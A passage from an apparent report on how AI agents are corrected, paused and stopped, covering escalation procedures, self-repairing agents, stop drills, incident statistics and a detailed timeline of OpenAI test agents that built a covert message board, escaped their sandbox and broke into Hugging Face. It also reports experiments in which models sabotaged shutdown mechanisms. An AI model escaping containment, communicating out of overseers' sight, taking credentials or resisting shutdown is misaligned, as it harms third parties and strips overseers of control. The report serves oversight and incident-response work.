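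The design is mostly a proposal. Tallam built and tested the core of the policy engine, but simulated the agent and the company's other controls. In 5,000 randomly generated cases where one agent or person had passed authority to another, the engine always worked out the agent's permissions correctly. Its decisions took about 5 to 15 millionths of a second on average. In a replay of one attack, an agent read confidential data and then tried to send a message outside the company, and the engine narrowed the agent's permissions. These tests show that the engine can apply its rules quickly and consistently, but not whether a real agent could continue its work sensibly after an interruption. Tallam leaves a test with live agents to later research.

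Tallam also acknowledges that the design doesn't improve poor decisions that lie within an agent's authority.

### Three responses to the same mistake

Suppose a company asks an agent to delete the records of customers who closed their accounts more than seven years ago. The agent uses the wrong date and starts deleting the records of customers who opened their accounts more than seven years ago, many of whom still buy from the company. The agent has permission to delete records, so no access rule prevents this. After ten seconds, a monitor detects that the agent has deleted the record of a customer who placed an order last week.

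How much the company loses depends on how the agent deletes the records. It might make a separate tool call for each one, deleting one every two seconds. Or it might start a script that deletes five per second, and wait 20 minutes for it to delete all 6,000 records on the wrong list. The table assumes that a pause or a change of permissions takes one second.

| Intervention | Records lost with separate calls | Records lost with the script | What the agent can do next |
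|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the instruction | About 6 | 6,000 | Continue with the right date |
| Withdraw permission to delete | About 6 | About 55 | Read records and prepare a new list |
| Pause the agent | About 6 | About 55 if the pause also stops the script, otherwise 6,000 | Nothing until someone resumes it |

Correction is the best choice when the agent makes separate calls, because the agent reads the correction with its next result, switches to the right date and finishes the job. If the agent runs a script instead, the correction arrives too late, because the agent reads nothing until the script has finished.

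Withdrawing the permission works in both cases, as long as the database checks permissions before every deletion. It does not require the agent to understand or accept anything. The agent can still prepare a correct list for a person to approve.

A pause is less predictable because it may stop the harness from running further actions but leave the script running on the database server. Whoever pauses the agent needs to know in advance which processes will stop. None of the three interventions restores the records already lost; the company needs a backup for that.

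### Incident response by the agent itself

An agent can also repair some damage itself. Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, describe a system that makes an agent respond to its own incidents. The name stands for Agent Incident Response, and the process has four steps:

1. After each completed action, the agent checks the rules that concern the tool it has just used. Each rule describes an incident in ordinary language, such as the copying of a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. The agent examines its environment and its recent steps to decide whether the description fits.
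2. If it does, the agent follows the rule's instructions for containment. In this example, it deletes the copy.
3. The agent then follows the instructions for recovery, here by confirming that no other sensitive files remain exposed. The system tells it to end the original task.
4. The agent writes a new rule based on the incident. In later tasks, it compares each new plan with this rule, and the system blocks a matching action before it runs. After the copied file, for example, the new rule blocks plans to copy files from system folders into users' folders.

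Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on 750 tasks for an agent that writes and runs code, 250 for a simulated household robot and 210 for an agent that uses a web browser. All three used OpenAI's GPT-5. The tasks invited harm, for instance by telling the robot to put a fork in a microwave. The researchers excluded tasks in which no incident occurred because the agent refused or failed, and judged the remaining results by hand. Adding up their results for each type of risk gives these totals:

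| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Covered by an effective new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 567 | 542 (96%) | All 122 that they counted as repairable | 535 (94%) |
| Household robot | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 (94%) | 138 (97%) |
| Browser | 47 | 44 (94%) | 43 (91%) | 43 (91%) |

The perfect repair rate for the code agent covers only about a fifth of its incidents. Xiao and colleagues did not score repair for the other 445 because they considered the effects irreversible. These include all eight incidents in which the agent deleted sensitive files. AIR detected all eight but could not restore the files. AIR checks an action only after it has finished, so it would also have been too late to protect the customer records if the agent had used the script.

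The check took 7 to 12 seconds on average, depending on the type of agent, and containment and recovery together took another 11 to 26 seconds. Writing the new rule added 36 to 94 seconds. The checks also slowed harmless work. Safe household tasks took 40 seconds instead of 27, and safe browser tasks took 91 instead of 65.

Xiao and colleagues knew of no earlier system to use as a baseline, so they compared AIR with versions that each lacked one part. When the rules gave no repair instructions, so the agent had to work out its own repairs, the household robot's success rate fell from 92% to 81% and the browser agent's from 98% to 77%. Repairs also took about 30% longer. The paper calculates these success rates slightly differently from the totals above.

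To test prevention, the researchers ran the same sample of tasks three times and let the agents keep their new rules between rounds. Incidents fell from 54 to 6 and then to 0 for the code agent, from 67 to 5 to 2 for the household robot, and from 8 to 1 to 0 for the browser agent. Because the tasks did not change, the results show that the agents stopped repeating known incidents, but they are weaker evidence of how well the rules would prevent new ones.

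AIR raised no false alarms on 50 safe household tasks and 35 safe browser tasks. These samples are too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of several percent, and the browser agent completed only 8 of its 35 tasks. The count also covers only safe tasks that AIR mistook for incidents, not harmless plans that the new rules would block.

The developers had a further advantage because they wrote the original rules from the test's own descriptions of each risk. When GPT-5 wrote the rules from a few examples, detection fell to 85% for the code agent and 89% for the browser agent. Some of its rules also required impossible repairs, such as restoring a deleted file.

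A more basic limit is that the agent judges its own actions. If it misunderstood the instruction to delete old customers, it may also see nothing wrong with the result. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that AIR depends on how well the agent reasons, and suggest passing uncertain cases to a person or a second system.

### Is correction usually better than stopping?

Correcting an agent preserves the work already done and can remove the misunderstanding that caused the problem. If a user instead stops the agent and restarts it with the same ambiguous instruction, it may make the same mistake again.

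There is little evidence that correction is usually better than stopping the agent. Neither Tallam nor Xiao and colleagues compared the two in the same incidents. *Wink* (2026), a study of misbehavior by coding agents in industrial use, points out that researchers designed and tested many such interventions on controlled benchmarks. AIR is only partly an example of correction, since it ends the task after the repair because the task is already compromised. Its results do suggest that a correction should tell the agent exactly what to do, because agents repaired less when they had to work it out themselves.

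A deployer can compare the two options by their expected costs. Correction is better when:

**(1 − q) × D < W**

Here q is the probability that the correction works, D is the average additional harm if it fails, and W is the value of the work that would be lost by stopping the agent. The comparison assumes that a successful correction causes no further harm.

Suppose a correction works 90% of the time on the earlier agent that deletes records one at a time. If it fails, the agent deletes another 150 records before someone stops it, and each costs $10 to reconstruct. The expected harm is 0.1 × $1,500 = $150. If stopping the agent would waste only $40 of work, stopping is better. But if the database keeps deleted records for a month and restoring one costs 10 cents, the expected harm is $1.50, and correction is better. The claim therefore holds best for mistakes that are cheap to reverse.

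Correcting an agent also assumes that the agent is merely mistaken and will follow the correction. It may not if an attacker has hijacked it through instructions hidden in a web page, or if it deliberately works around restrictions, as OpenAI's long-running model did. In such cases, the deployer needs an intervention that other software enforces, such as withdrawing permissions or ending the session.

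An immediate automatic stop is better when serious harm would become irreversible before a person could respond, and a simple measurement can detect the danger. Both were true of Knight's failure. In the customer example, a rule could end any process that deletes more than 20 customer records within ten seconds. The script would reach that limit after about four seconds, well before the monitor noticed the recent order. The rule would also interrupt legitimate bulk deletions unless someone had authorised them in advance.

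Stopping an agent can itself cause harm, just as an escalator that halts suddenly can injure its riders. If an agent moves records between databases by deleting each one from the old database before writing it to the new one, stopping it between the two steps loses a record. The deployer can reduce this risk by letting the agent finish the current record before it stops.

An automatic stop can also be a pause that preserves the agent's state. A person can then resume the agent, correct it, narrow its permissions or end the session, so a false alarm causes only a delay. The length of the delay depends on how quickly the alarm reaches someone who is allowed to decide.

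## Who decides to intervene, and how does a warning reach them?

A warning about an agent does not always come from a monitor. It may come from a customer, a supplier or an employee in another department, and these people usually have no control over the agent. Perez argues that a stop button is of little use unless an organisation has also settled who may press it and when. He divides the problem into four questions:

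1. **Technical affordances:** What can technically be stopped, how quickly, and with what side effects?
2. **Interruption authority:** Who may stop it, under what conditions, and against whose objection?
3. **Epistemic triggers:** What evidence is enough to justify a stop?
4. **Epistemic standing:** Whose knowledge counts when people start, confirm or contest a stop?

Anyone who sees danger on an escalator may press the stop button, but with AI agents, the person who sees the danger is often not the one who may intervene.

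### The clerk who cannot stop the payments

Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices and sends a batch of payments to the bank every hour, and the bank cannot recall them. At 10:10, a supplier phones a purchasing clerk about an overdue bill of $40,000. The clerk finds that the agent paid it yesterday, but to an account the supplier has never had. Someone had emailed the agent a false change of account details. By 10:20, the clerk has found similar changes for three other suppliers, who are due to receive $90,000 in the 11:00 batch.

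| Question | Answer at this company | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What can be stopped? | IT can pause the agent, and finance can block its access to the bank | Either would stop the 11:00 batch, but neither would recover the $40,000 |
| Who may stop it? | The finance director; IT may do so only for technical faults | The engineer on duty has the button but not the permission |
| What evidence is enough? | A failed payment, or a daily total above $500,000 | Neither has occurred |
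| Whose knowledge counts? | That of finance staff and the monitoring software | Nobody is obliged to act on the clerk's phone call |

The clerk knows about the fraud but cannot stop the agent. The engineer could stop it but lacks the authority, and the finance director, who has the authority, is on a flight until 13:00. The company loses the $90,000 even though its controls work and all its employees follow the rules.

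People who notice a problem may have a reason to keep quiet. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts an Anthropic experiment in which its model Claude ran an office vending machine. Claude repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave employees steep discounts when they asked. The customers were in the best position to see that Claude was losing money, but they were getting the discounts.

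### Who may recommend a shutdown, and who may order one

Oil refineries similarly separate the people who see a danger from those who may act on it. US federal law assigns emergency shutdowns to "qualified operators". Perez explains that the worker closest to a hazard has only the right to refuse work that he reasonably believes would kill or seriously injure him. He can leave the unit, but doing so does not shut it down.

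After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California began requiring refinery employers to guarantee every employee the authority to recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard. The qualified operator in charge of the unit has the authority to order one. The rule lets all employees contribute what they know without letting all of them shut down a refinery, which is dangerous if the steps are done in the wrong order.

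The manufacturer could adopt the same division, giving the clerk the right to recommend a stop and the engineer on duty the authority to order one without waiting for the finance director. But the clerk's recommendation would achieve little if it sat unread in an inbox.

### An escalation procedure

Escalation means passing a warning or decision to someone with more authority or knowledge. A procedure for the payment agent could start with three severity levels, each with its own decision-maker and time limit.

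| Level | Example | Decision-maker, then deputy | Time limit for each | If neither answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Query | The agent has entered an invoice twice | Accounts clerk, then another accounts clerk | 4 hours | The software holds that payment |
| 2. Suspected harm | One supplier's bank details have changed without confirmation | Finance manager on duty, then the accounts supervisor | 15 minutes | The software holds all payments to that supplier |
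| 3. Imminent, irreversible harm | Money is about to go to accounts that a supplier has disowned | Engineer on duty, then the finance manager on duty | 5 minutes | The software pauses the agent and blocks its access to the bank |

The company keeps a rota with a name and phone number for every role and hour. The procedure then has six steps:

1. **Report.** Any employee can call one number or fill in one form. The report states what the person saw, which agent is involved and when the harm would become irreversible.
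2. **Acknowledge.** The system confirms at once that it has received the warning, and shows who is dealing with it.
3. **Set the level.** The person reporting chooses a level, and takes the higher one if in doubt. Only the decision-maker can lower it.
4. **Decide.** The decision-maker stops the agent, restricts it or lets it continue, and records the reason. If the time limit passes, the warning goes to the deputy, and after a second limit the software carries out the default action.
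5. **Preserve evidence.** The software copies the activity log, the agent's instructions and memory, the queue of payments, and the times of the warning and decision to a place that the agent cannot change. This must not delay the stop.
6. **Review.** Within two working days, someone who did not make the decision checks whether the level, the decision and the time limits were right. The review includes warnings that the decision-maker rejected.

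In the example, the clerk reports a level 3 warning at 10:20. If neither the engineer nor the finance manager answers, the software pauses the agent at 10:30, half an hour before the batch.

The company has to set the time limits by working backwards from the moment the harm becomes irreversible. If the agent sent payments every five minutes, two five-minute limits would be too long. The software would have to pause the agent as soon as the report arrived, then look for a decision-maker.

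Railways used a default of this kind long before computers. When a train broke down, its guard walked back along the line and clipped small explosive charges to the rail to warn the next driver. Perez quotes the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules, which required a driver who set off a charge to stop and then proceed cautiously. If no further signal followed, the driver had to treat the silence as a danger signal.

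The acknowledgement matters because people who get no response may act on their own. At London's Holland Park station in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm when smoke filled a carriage. The alarm worked, but nobody told them so and the doors stayed shut. About thirteen people, including children, climbed out onto the track.

People can also misread a warning that reaches them. In 2014, control room alarms at a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, showed high pressure in the equipment. The operators attributed it to a familiar problem with condensed liquid in the pipes. The cause was actually a toxic chemical, which killed four workers. An engineer who often sees harmless payment errors could make the same mistake, so the clerk's report should include the supplier's confirmation that the account is not its own, which rules out the usual explanation.

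### How reliable are human overseers?

An escalation procedure depends on people who pay attention and are willing to act. Perez summarises several weaknesses that researchers have found in human overseers. Automation bias leads people to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, while algorithm aversion leads them to override it when it is right. People also become less vigilant when they watch a process that rarely needs intervention, as supervisors of agents often do. In tests where AI models tried to undermine their human evaluators, the evaluators' growing inattention and trust contributed as much to the models' success as the models' skill did.

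Perez also cites Ben Green's study of 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms. Green concluded that such policies make the algorithms seem legitimate by promising a check that people cannot perform. Overseers may then take the blame for failures they had no real means of preventing.

Even trained professionals with the controls, clear authority and a rule for when to act often fail to stop. If an aircraft's approach is unstable, for example because it is too fast or too high shortly before landing, the pilots are required to break off the landing, climb and try again. According to a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation report that Perez cites, pilots perform this "go-around" in only about 3% of unstable approaches. The aviation industry has responded with automatic warnings that are hard to ignore.

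Most landings after an unstable approach presumably end safely, so pilots learn that continuing usually works. After many false alarms, someone who supervises an agent may likewise learn that letting it continue usually works.

Many agents ask their users to approve individual actions, but Willison argues that people who have to click "OK" every few steps will not keep an agent safe. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an approval rate of 93% in discussing how people handle agents' permissions. If 95 of every 100 requests are harmless, a careful user would approve 95 of them, so a high rate does not prove that users are careless. A better test would be to mix a few harmful requests in with the ordinary ones and count how many the user refuses.

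Data from real use suggest that people change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions with Claude Code and with Anthropic's models through its API. According to jc-aiwiki, an unofficial summary of the study, new users let Claude Code run without asking them to approve each action about 20% of the time, compared with more than 40% for users with at least 750 sessions. But the rate at which users interrupt the agent also rises, from 5% after about ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users.

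These two trends are compatible. A user who reviews each action before it runs can refuse a bad one and has little need to interrupt, while a user who lets the agent run has to interrupt when something looks wrong. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* notes that experienced users interrupt more often during complex tasks, so part of the increase may come from harder work. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how many harmful actions users missed or whether they interrupted in time.

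An agent becomes harder to watch as it works for longer. The same summary puts the typical stretch of work at about 45 seconds, but the longest stretches (the top 0.1%) grew from less than 25 minutes to more than 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Few people can watch a screen closely for 45 minutes when usually nothing goes wrong.

### Stop first or ask first?

When a monitor raises an alarm, the software can stop the agent and then ask a person to review the case, or it can let the agent continue until a person approves the stop. Perez notes that the safest design is sometimes for the machine to stop itself before calling a person. Many chemical plants work this way, with sensors that trigger an automatic shutdown when a measurement crosses a limit. Often, a loss of power or signal also moves the plant towards a safe state.

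If nobody responds, an agent that waits for review stays paused, while an agent that can be stopped only with a person's approval keeps running. The escalation procedure above falls between the two because, by default, it stops the agent automatically after a delay.

Stopping an agent before reviewing a warning is better if the expected harm this prevents exceeds the expected loss from needless pauses, which is the same comparison used to set an alarm threshold. If the harm and the loss both grow at a steady rate during the review, a longer review makes the choice matter more but doesn't change which option is better.

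Suppose the payment agent sent money continuously, and a real fault cost $3,000 per minute. Pausing a harmless agent costs $10 per minute in late payments, and only 2% of alarms are real. For each minute of review, asking first costs an average of 0.02 × $3,000 = $60, and stopping first costs an average of 0.98 × $10 = $9.80. Stopping first is better, although 49 of every 50 stops are unnecessary. Over a 20-minute review, stopping first saves an average of about $1,000 per alarm.

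Asking a person first is better when the pause itself would be disruptive or dangerous. Halting a chemical plant abruptly can cause the chemical release that the halt was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in a fixed order. Stopping an agent halfway through moving records between databases requires similar care. A company can also combine the arrangements by letting software pause an agent automatically but requiring a person's approval to end the session.

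Reviewers can still be inattentive when an agent is stopped first. A reviewer who has released 49 harmless agents may release the fiftieth without looking. But the agent stays stopped until the reviewer acts, whereas an agent that is stopped only after someone approves keeps running if that person does nothing.

### What stopped 1,213 harmful AI systems?

Perez examined how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. He used the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms involving AI, which contained 1,480 incidents. He developed his method on 80 of them and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400 by what stopped the system, if anything, and whether it could have been stopped. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

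| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company's decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order by a government agency or executive | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |
| Nothing | 972 |

Nothing stopped the system in about 80% of the incidents. Institutions made 209 of the 241 stops. Perez did not count a withdrawal as a stop if the harm was already complete, as when a shopping centre took its security robots out of service after one hit a small child.

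In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone had a way to stop the system and did not use it. In the other 632, a stop would have been possible but something was missing. Perez classified the missing element as legal or institutional in 506 of these, meaning the technical means existed but nobody had the authority to use them or require their use. In the remaining 126, someone would first have had to build the technology.

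The pattern was different for systems that pursued a goal over several steps with little supervision. Of the 120 such incidents, 38 ended with a stop. In another 35, something needed for a stop was missing, and in 30 of these it was the technology. That leaves 47 incidents in which a stop was available and nobody used it, so unused controls were more common than missing ones.

We can learn little from this evidence about the software agents that companies use today, because Perez's category includes self-driving cars and patrolling robots. Only 6 of the 30 cases with missing technology involved software agents.

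The database also contains only reported incidents. If a company quietly stops an agent before it does any damage, the case is unlikely to appear, so 80% is not the probability that a malfunctioning agent will keep running. The median incident dates from 2024, and visible harms such as deepfakes are more likely to be reported than less visible failures.

The classifications are uncertain. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed in 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. They often disagreed about whether a stop had been available or merely possible, for instance when a company could have switched off its own system but had no duty to. Two models can also make the same mistake, as an agent and its monitor can. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, mostly difficult ones, and changed the classifications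 of 5.

The result about missing authority depends heavily on one rule. Perez told the models to treat harms from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps, although he acknowledges that reliably screening such content in advance is not technically feasible. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases classified as legal gaps. Reclassifying all 249 as technical gaps would reduce the legal share from 80% to 41%. The high share of incidents without a stop is more robust, at 83% among the 677 incidents that both models classified identically from the start.

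### Is the stop order genuine?

Allowing more people to stop an agent also creates more opportunities to misuse that power. Perez describes a case from *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents on a public messaging platform. A stranger changed his display name to that of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. The agent did so, deleted its files and gave him its administrative privileges. It had identified him mainly by his display name and tone.

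A stop order therefore needs two checks. Authentication establishes who sent it, and authorisation establishes whether the sender may give that order. Perez recommends that both checks and the stop mechanism work independently of the agent. The agent then cannot refuse a genuine order or be talked into accepting a false one.

For the payment agent, the engineer could log in to a separate control page with a password and a security key. The page would check the rota, then send orders to the harness to pause the agent and to the bank to reject its credentials. Each order should name the agent and expire after a few minutes, so that an attacker cannot copy an old one and reuse it.

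Strict checks can also delay a genuine order to stop the agent. To limit this delay, the company could match each check to the damage a false order could do. Any logged-in employee could pause the agent for 30 minutes, since a false alarm would only delay some payments. Deleting the agent's files or transferring control of it would require two authorised people. Under these rules, the stranger in the *Agents of Chaos* case could have caused an interruption at most.

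Some people will abuse the ability to pause an agent, even if pausing is harmless. One British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Unlike an escalator button, a company login records who used it, which should discourage pranks.

For agents that control physical equipment, Perez proposes a marked manual control that anyone present can use without a password. His example is an agent that lets an oven overheat while the only person at home is a child without an account. Requiring authentication would do more harm than good in that case, because the danger is obvious and switching off the oven is safe.

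The system should also show whether a warning comes from a person or a program. In the vending-machine experiment that Gardhouse and colleagues recount, Claude offered to deliver products in person. When someone pointed out that it was a computer program, it tried to contact Anthropic's security team as if there were an emergency.

### Stop drills

An organisation can test all this by practising it. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that it has stopped all activity and can no longer access any systems. The article recommends that organisations give agents no access to their systems until they are sure the agents will stop when told to.

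The agent's own reply is poor evidence that it has stopped. Perez cites an experiment with more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their task. Some did so in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. The situations were artificial, and a test with more realistic tasks found that models resisted shutdown in only about 16% of cases. Both rates are high enough that a drill should test the agent's credentials directly and look for processes that are still running.

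The drill should also test the people. For the payment agent, an employee could report a made-up fraud late on a Friday, without telling the engineer on duty in advance. The company would run the agent on a copy of its payment system and measure how long each step takes, from the report to the last attempted payment. It could repeat the drill with the engineer's phone switched off, to check that the deputy answers and that the default action works.

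Practice and reminders may make people more willing to act. In February 2026, a man became trapped on an escalator at Davis station near Boston, and riders walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. The button was there both times, but two accidents cannot show that the campaign made the difference.

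Passing a drill is weaker evidence than failing one. If an agent stops correctly in 20 out of 20 drills, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%, even if the drills exactly match real emergencies. A company therefore can't realistically wait until it is sure that an agent will stop, but it can repeat the drills after every major change to the model, the harness or the staff rota, and limit the agent's access according to the damage a failed stop would cause.

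Homeland Security News Wire also recommends that organisations run drills with several agents working as a team, since one agent may continue what another has stopped doing. It cites the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which were supposed to work separately but found a way to communicate. In that case, too, people had received warnings before the agents were stopped.

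## Why did repeated warnings not stop the agents that broke into Hugging Face?

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for people to download. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's internal systems and took credentials, private data and source code. OpenAI staff had noticed related behavior three times before then, first around 26 May. They did not begin to stop the agents until 19 July, about 54 days after they first noticed it.

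Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's decisions comes from the company's August technical report. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents themselves for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent worked in its own sandbox without direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. The agents could install software from Artifactory, a storage service inside OpenAI's research network. Sharing this service gave them a way to reach each other and eventually the internet.

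About 95% of the agents in the attack used an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers.

### The warnings in May and June

On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, so Artifactory became an unofficial message board. On 26 May, agents exploited a weakness in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access.

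That team had therefore seen both behaviors that later made the intrusion possible. OpenAI does not report whom the team told or whether it had authority to stop the training.

Training continued, and this had lasting effects. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI began training the persistent research model on 11 June and gave it access to Artifactory, where it could use the earlier agents' notes. A model in training becomes more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward, including successful cheating. OpenAI later found that serious cases of unauthorised communication rose sharply during one of the training runs that produced this model.

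The second warning was more specific. Agents gained administrator access to Artifactory on 26 June, and the next day a security tool detected that something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other systems. The response staff on call then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

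The responders had detected the activity and correctly identified its source, but the staff made the wrong decision about it. OpenAI does not give their reasons. A hacking test produces scans and break-ins even when it goes as planned, so the alert may have looked like normal work. The staff may also have believed that the agents could do no harm outside the research network.

The earlier comparison of benefits and drawbacks would have favoured a pause. The responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so p was close to 1, and they could have restarted the test later. Letting it run made sense only if they expected almost no harm. Their mistake may have been harder to see at the time, though, if many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. OpenAI doesn't report how many had.

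Two days after the alert, the agents were running their own commands inside Artifactory. Late on 4 July, they overloaded it, and it stopped working.

### A stop that lasted two days

On 5 July, another alert led responders to a user account and scripts that the agents had created. These showed that the agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory. This time OpenAI acted the same day, taking the service offline and revoking the agents' credentials. It then switched to a newly installed copy, which erased the message board. It also closed the weaknesses it had found. Wijk and colleagues add that OpenAI paused some evaluations during this work. The cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

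OpenAI had repaired the software but left in place the conditions that led the agents to attack it. It put the same research model back on the same test, again with access to a shared copy of Artifactory. Many of the test's tasks were probably impossible, and an agent can succeed at an impossible task only by cheating. OpenAI later calculated that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

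The leaders responsible for incident response also lacked information that OpenAI already had. OpenAI writes that the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to these leaders on 5 and 6 July, but responders had identified the board eight days earlier. OpenAI does not explain why this knowledge did not reach the leaders. If it had, they might have treated the damage to Artifactory as part of a longer pattern rather than a software fault.

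The new copy of Artifactory went online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. The agents' first attempts to reach the internet through it failed, but one succeeded at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about 47 hours after the repair. By that evening, agents had built a new message board. OpenAI doesn't mention any attempt to break the repaired system before letting the tests resume.

On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and shared them on the message board. At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, an agent got one of Hugging Face's servers to release confidential data. Twenty-six minutes later, Hugging Face's own production credentials were on the board. By 13 July, agents had run code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

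OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test at any time during those three days, but OpenAI reports no internal alert about the attack. The agents stated their plans in their recorded reasoning. OpenAI already used automatic monitors to read such reasoning, but mainly for agents that wrote code for its employees, not for research tests. The company had collected the evidence without arranging for anyone to act on it, as Knight Capital had with its emails.

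### Hugging Face stops an unknown attacker

Hugging Face could see only the activity on its own side. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that the company uses a language model to sort its security alerts and that a combination of signals revealed the intrusion. Staff closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, all of which they could do without knowing who was behind the attack.

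According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team cut network access. Some of the agents still running noticed that their credentials no longer worked. One assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait.

The attack had already shrunk by then. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that an outside process ended them. Nothing suggests that anyone stopped them because of the attack.

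To find out what had happened, Hugging Face had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of days. It first tried models from commercial providers, but their safeguards blocked real attack commands without distinguishing investigators from attackers. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving its systems.

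On 27 July, Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. It covers about 17,600 actions that investigators recovered, partly from the agents' logs on an outside sandbox. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the account's finding that the agents accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with cyber tests. Willison (2026), writing under the same title as Hugging Face's account, quotes the company's main lesson, that ordinary weaknesses do defenders more harm when an attacker can test many routes at machine speed.

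Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that the weekend slowed its response, since 11 July was a Saturday. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on weekends, though the company doesn't say whether that made a difference.

Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack starts at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, while OpenAI dates the compromise from 11 July, probably because Hugging Face includes the agents' preparations on the outside sandbox they used as a base. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian quotes Hugging Face as saying the agents spent about two and a half days inside its own systems. That fits the 58 hours between the first release of data in OpenAI's chronology and the last recorded action.

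OpenAI records the message board's first entry at 16:01 UTC on 8 July, while Wijk and colleagues date its first message to about 23:00. They also describe an agent that spent about seven hours creating test entries before it wrote to anyone, so OpenAI's time is probably that of the first test entry.

### How OpenAI learned that the attacker was its own

Hugging Face wrote in its 16 July disclosure that it did not know which model the attacker had used. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted open model. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer that wanted to know whether the attack had affected its data. Willison's timeline lists this contact under 16 July, but the 17 July date comes from OpenAI's written report, which is more specific.

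Hugging Face had ended the attack on its own systems but could do nothing about the agents' other activities. The tests were still running at OpenAI, and on 19 July agents began taking over more of its research network. A security tool flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory at 12:03 UTC. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later.

The agents kept extending their access during those hours. By 14:43, they had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the tool that had raised the alert. They then took control of the underlying machine and created a new administrator account. OpenAI doesn't say when a person first looked at the alert, so outsiders can't tell how much of the delay passed before anyone noticed it and how much was spent deciding what to do or carrying out the decision.

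At first, nobody connected this activity with Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack. Its investigators had also found the internet address of OpenAI's Artifactory. When the companies put their evidence together, they realised they were probably investigating the same incident. On 21 July, OpenAI announced its part in the attack.

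The table shows how long each warning came before the intrusion, and before OpenAI started to stop the agents.

| Event | Time before the intrusion of 11 July | Time before the stop of 19 July |
|---|---|---|
| A team sees the message board and forbidden internet access (about 26 May) | 46 days | 54 days |
| Staff advise that the run need not stop (27 June) | 14 days | 22 days |
| Responders find that agents have taken over Artifactory (5 July) | 6 days | 14 days |
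| Agents enter Hugging Face's systems (11 July) | None | 8 days |
| Hugging Face discloses the attack (16 July) | Five days too late | 3 days |

The middle column matters most for prevention. OpenAI had weeks to prevent the attack, but once it began, the agents captured their first credentials in less than half an hour. Stopping the tests in May or June might not have been enough, though. OpenAI interrupted them on 5 July, and the attack followed because OpenAI restarted them without removing the cause.

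OpenAI still needed time after 19 July to stop all work with the models. It reported that all work with this family of research models was shut down by 23 July, and on 25 July it halted all training and use of the model at issue and its derivatives. On 29 July, it found and shut down another version from the same family.

### What METR and Redwood found

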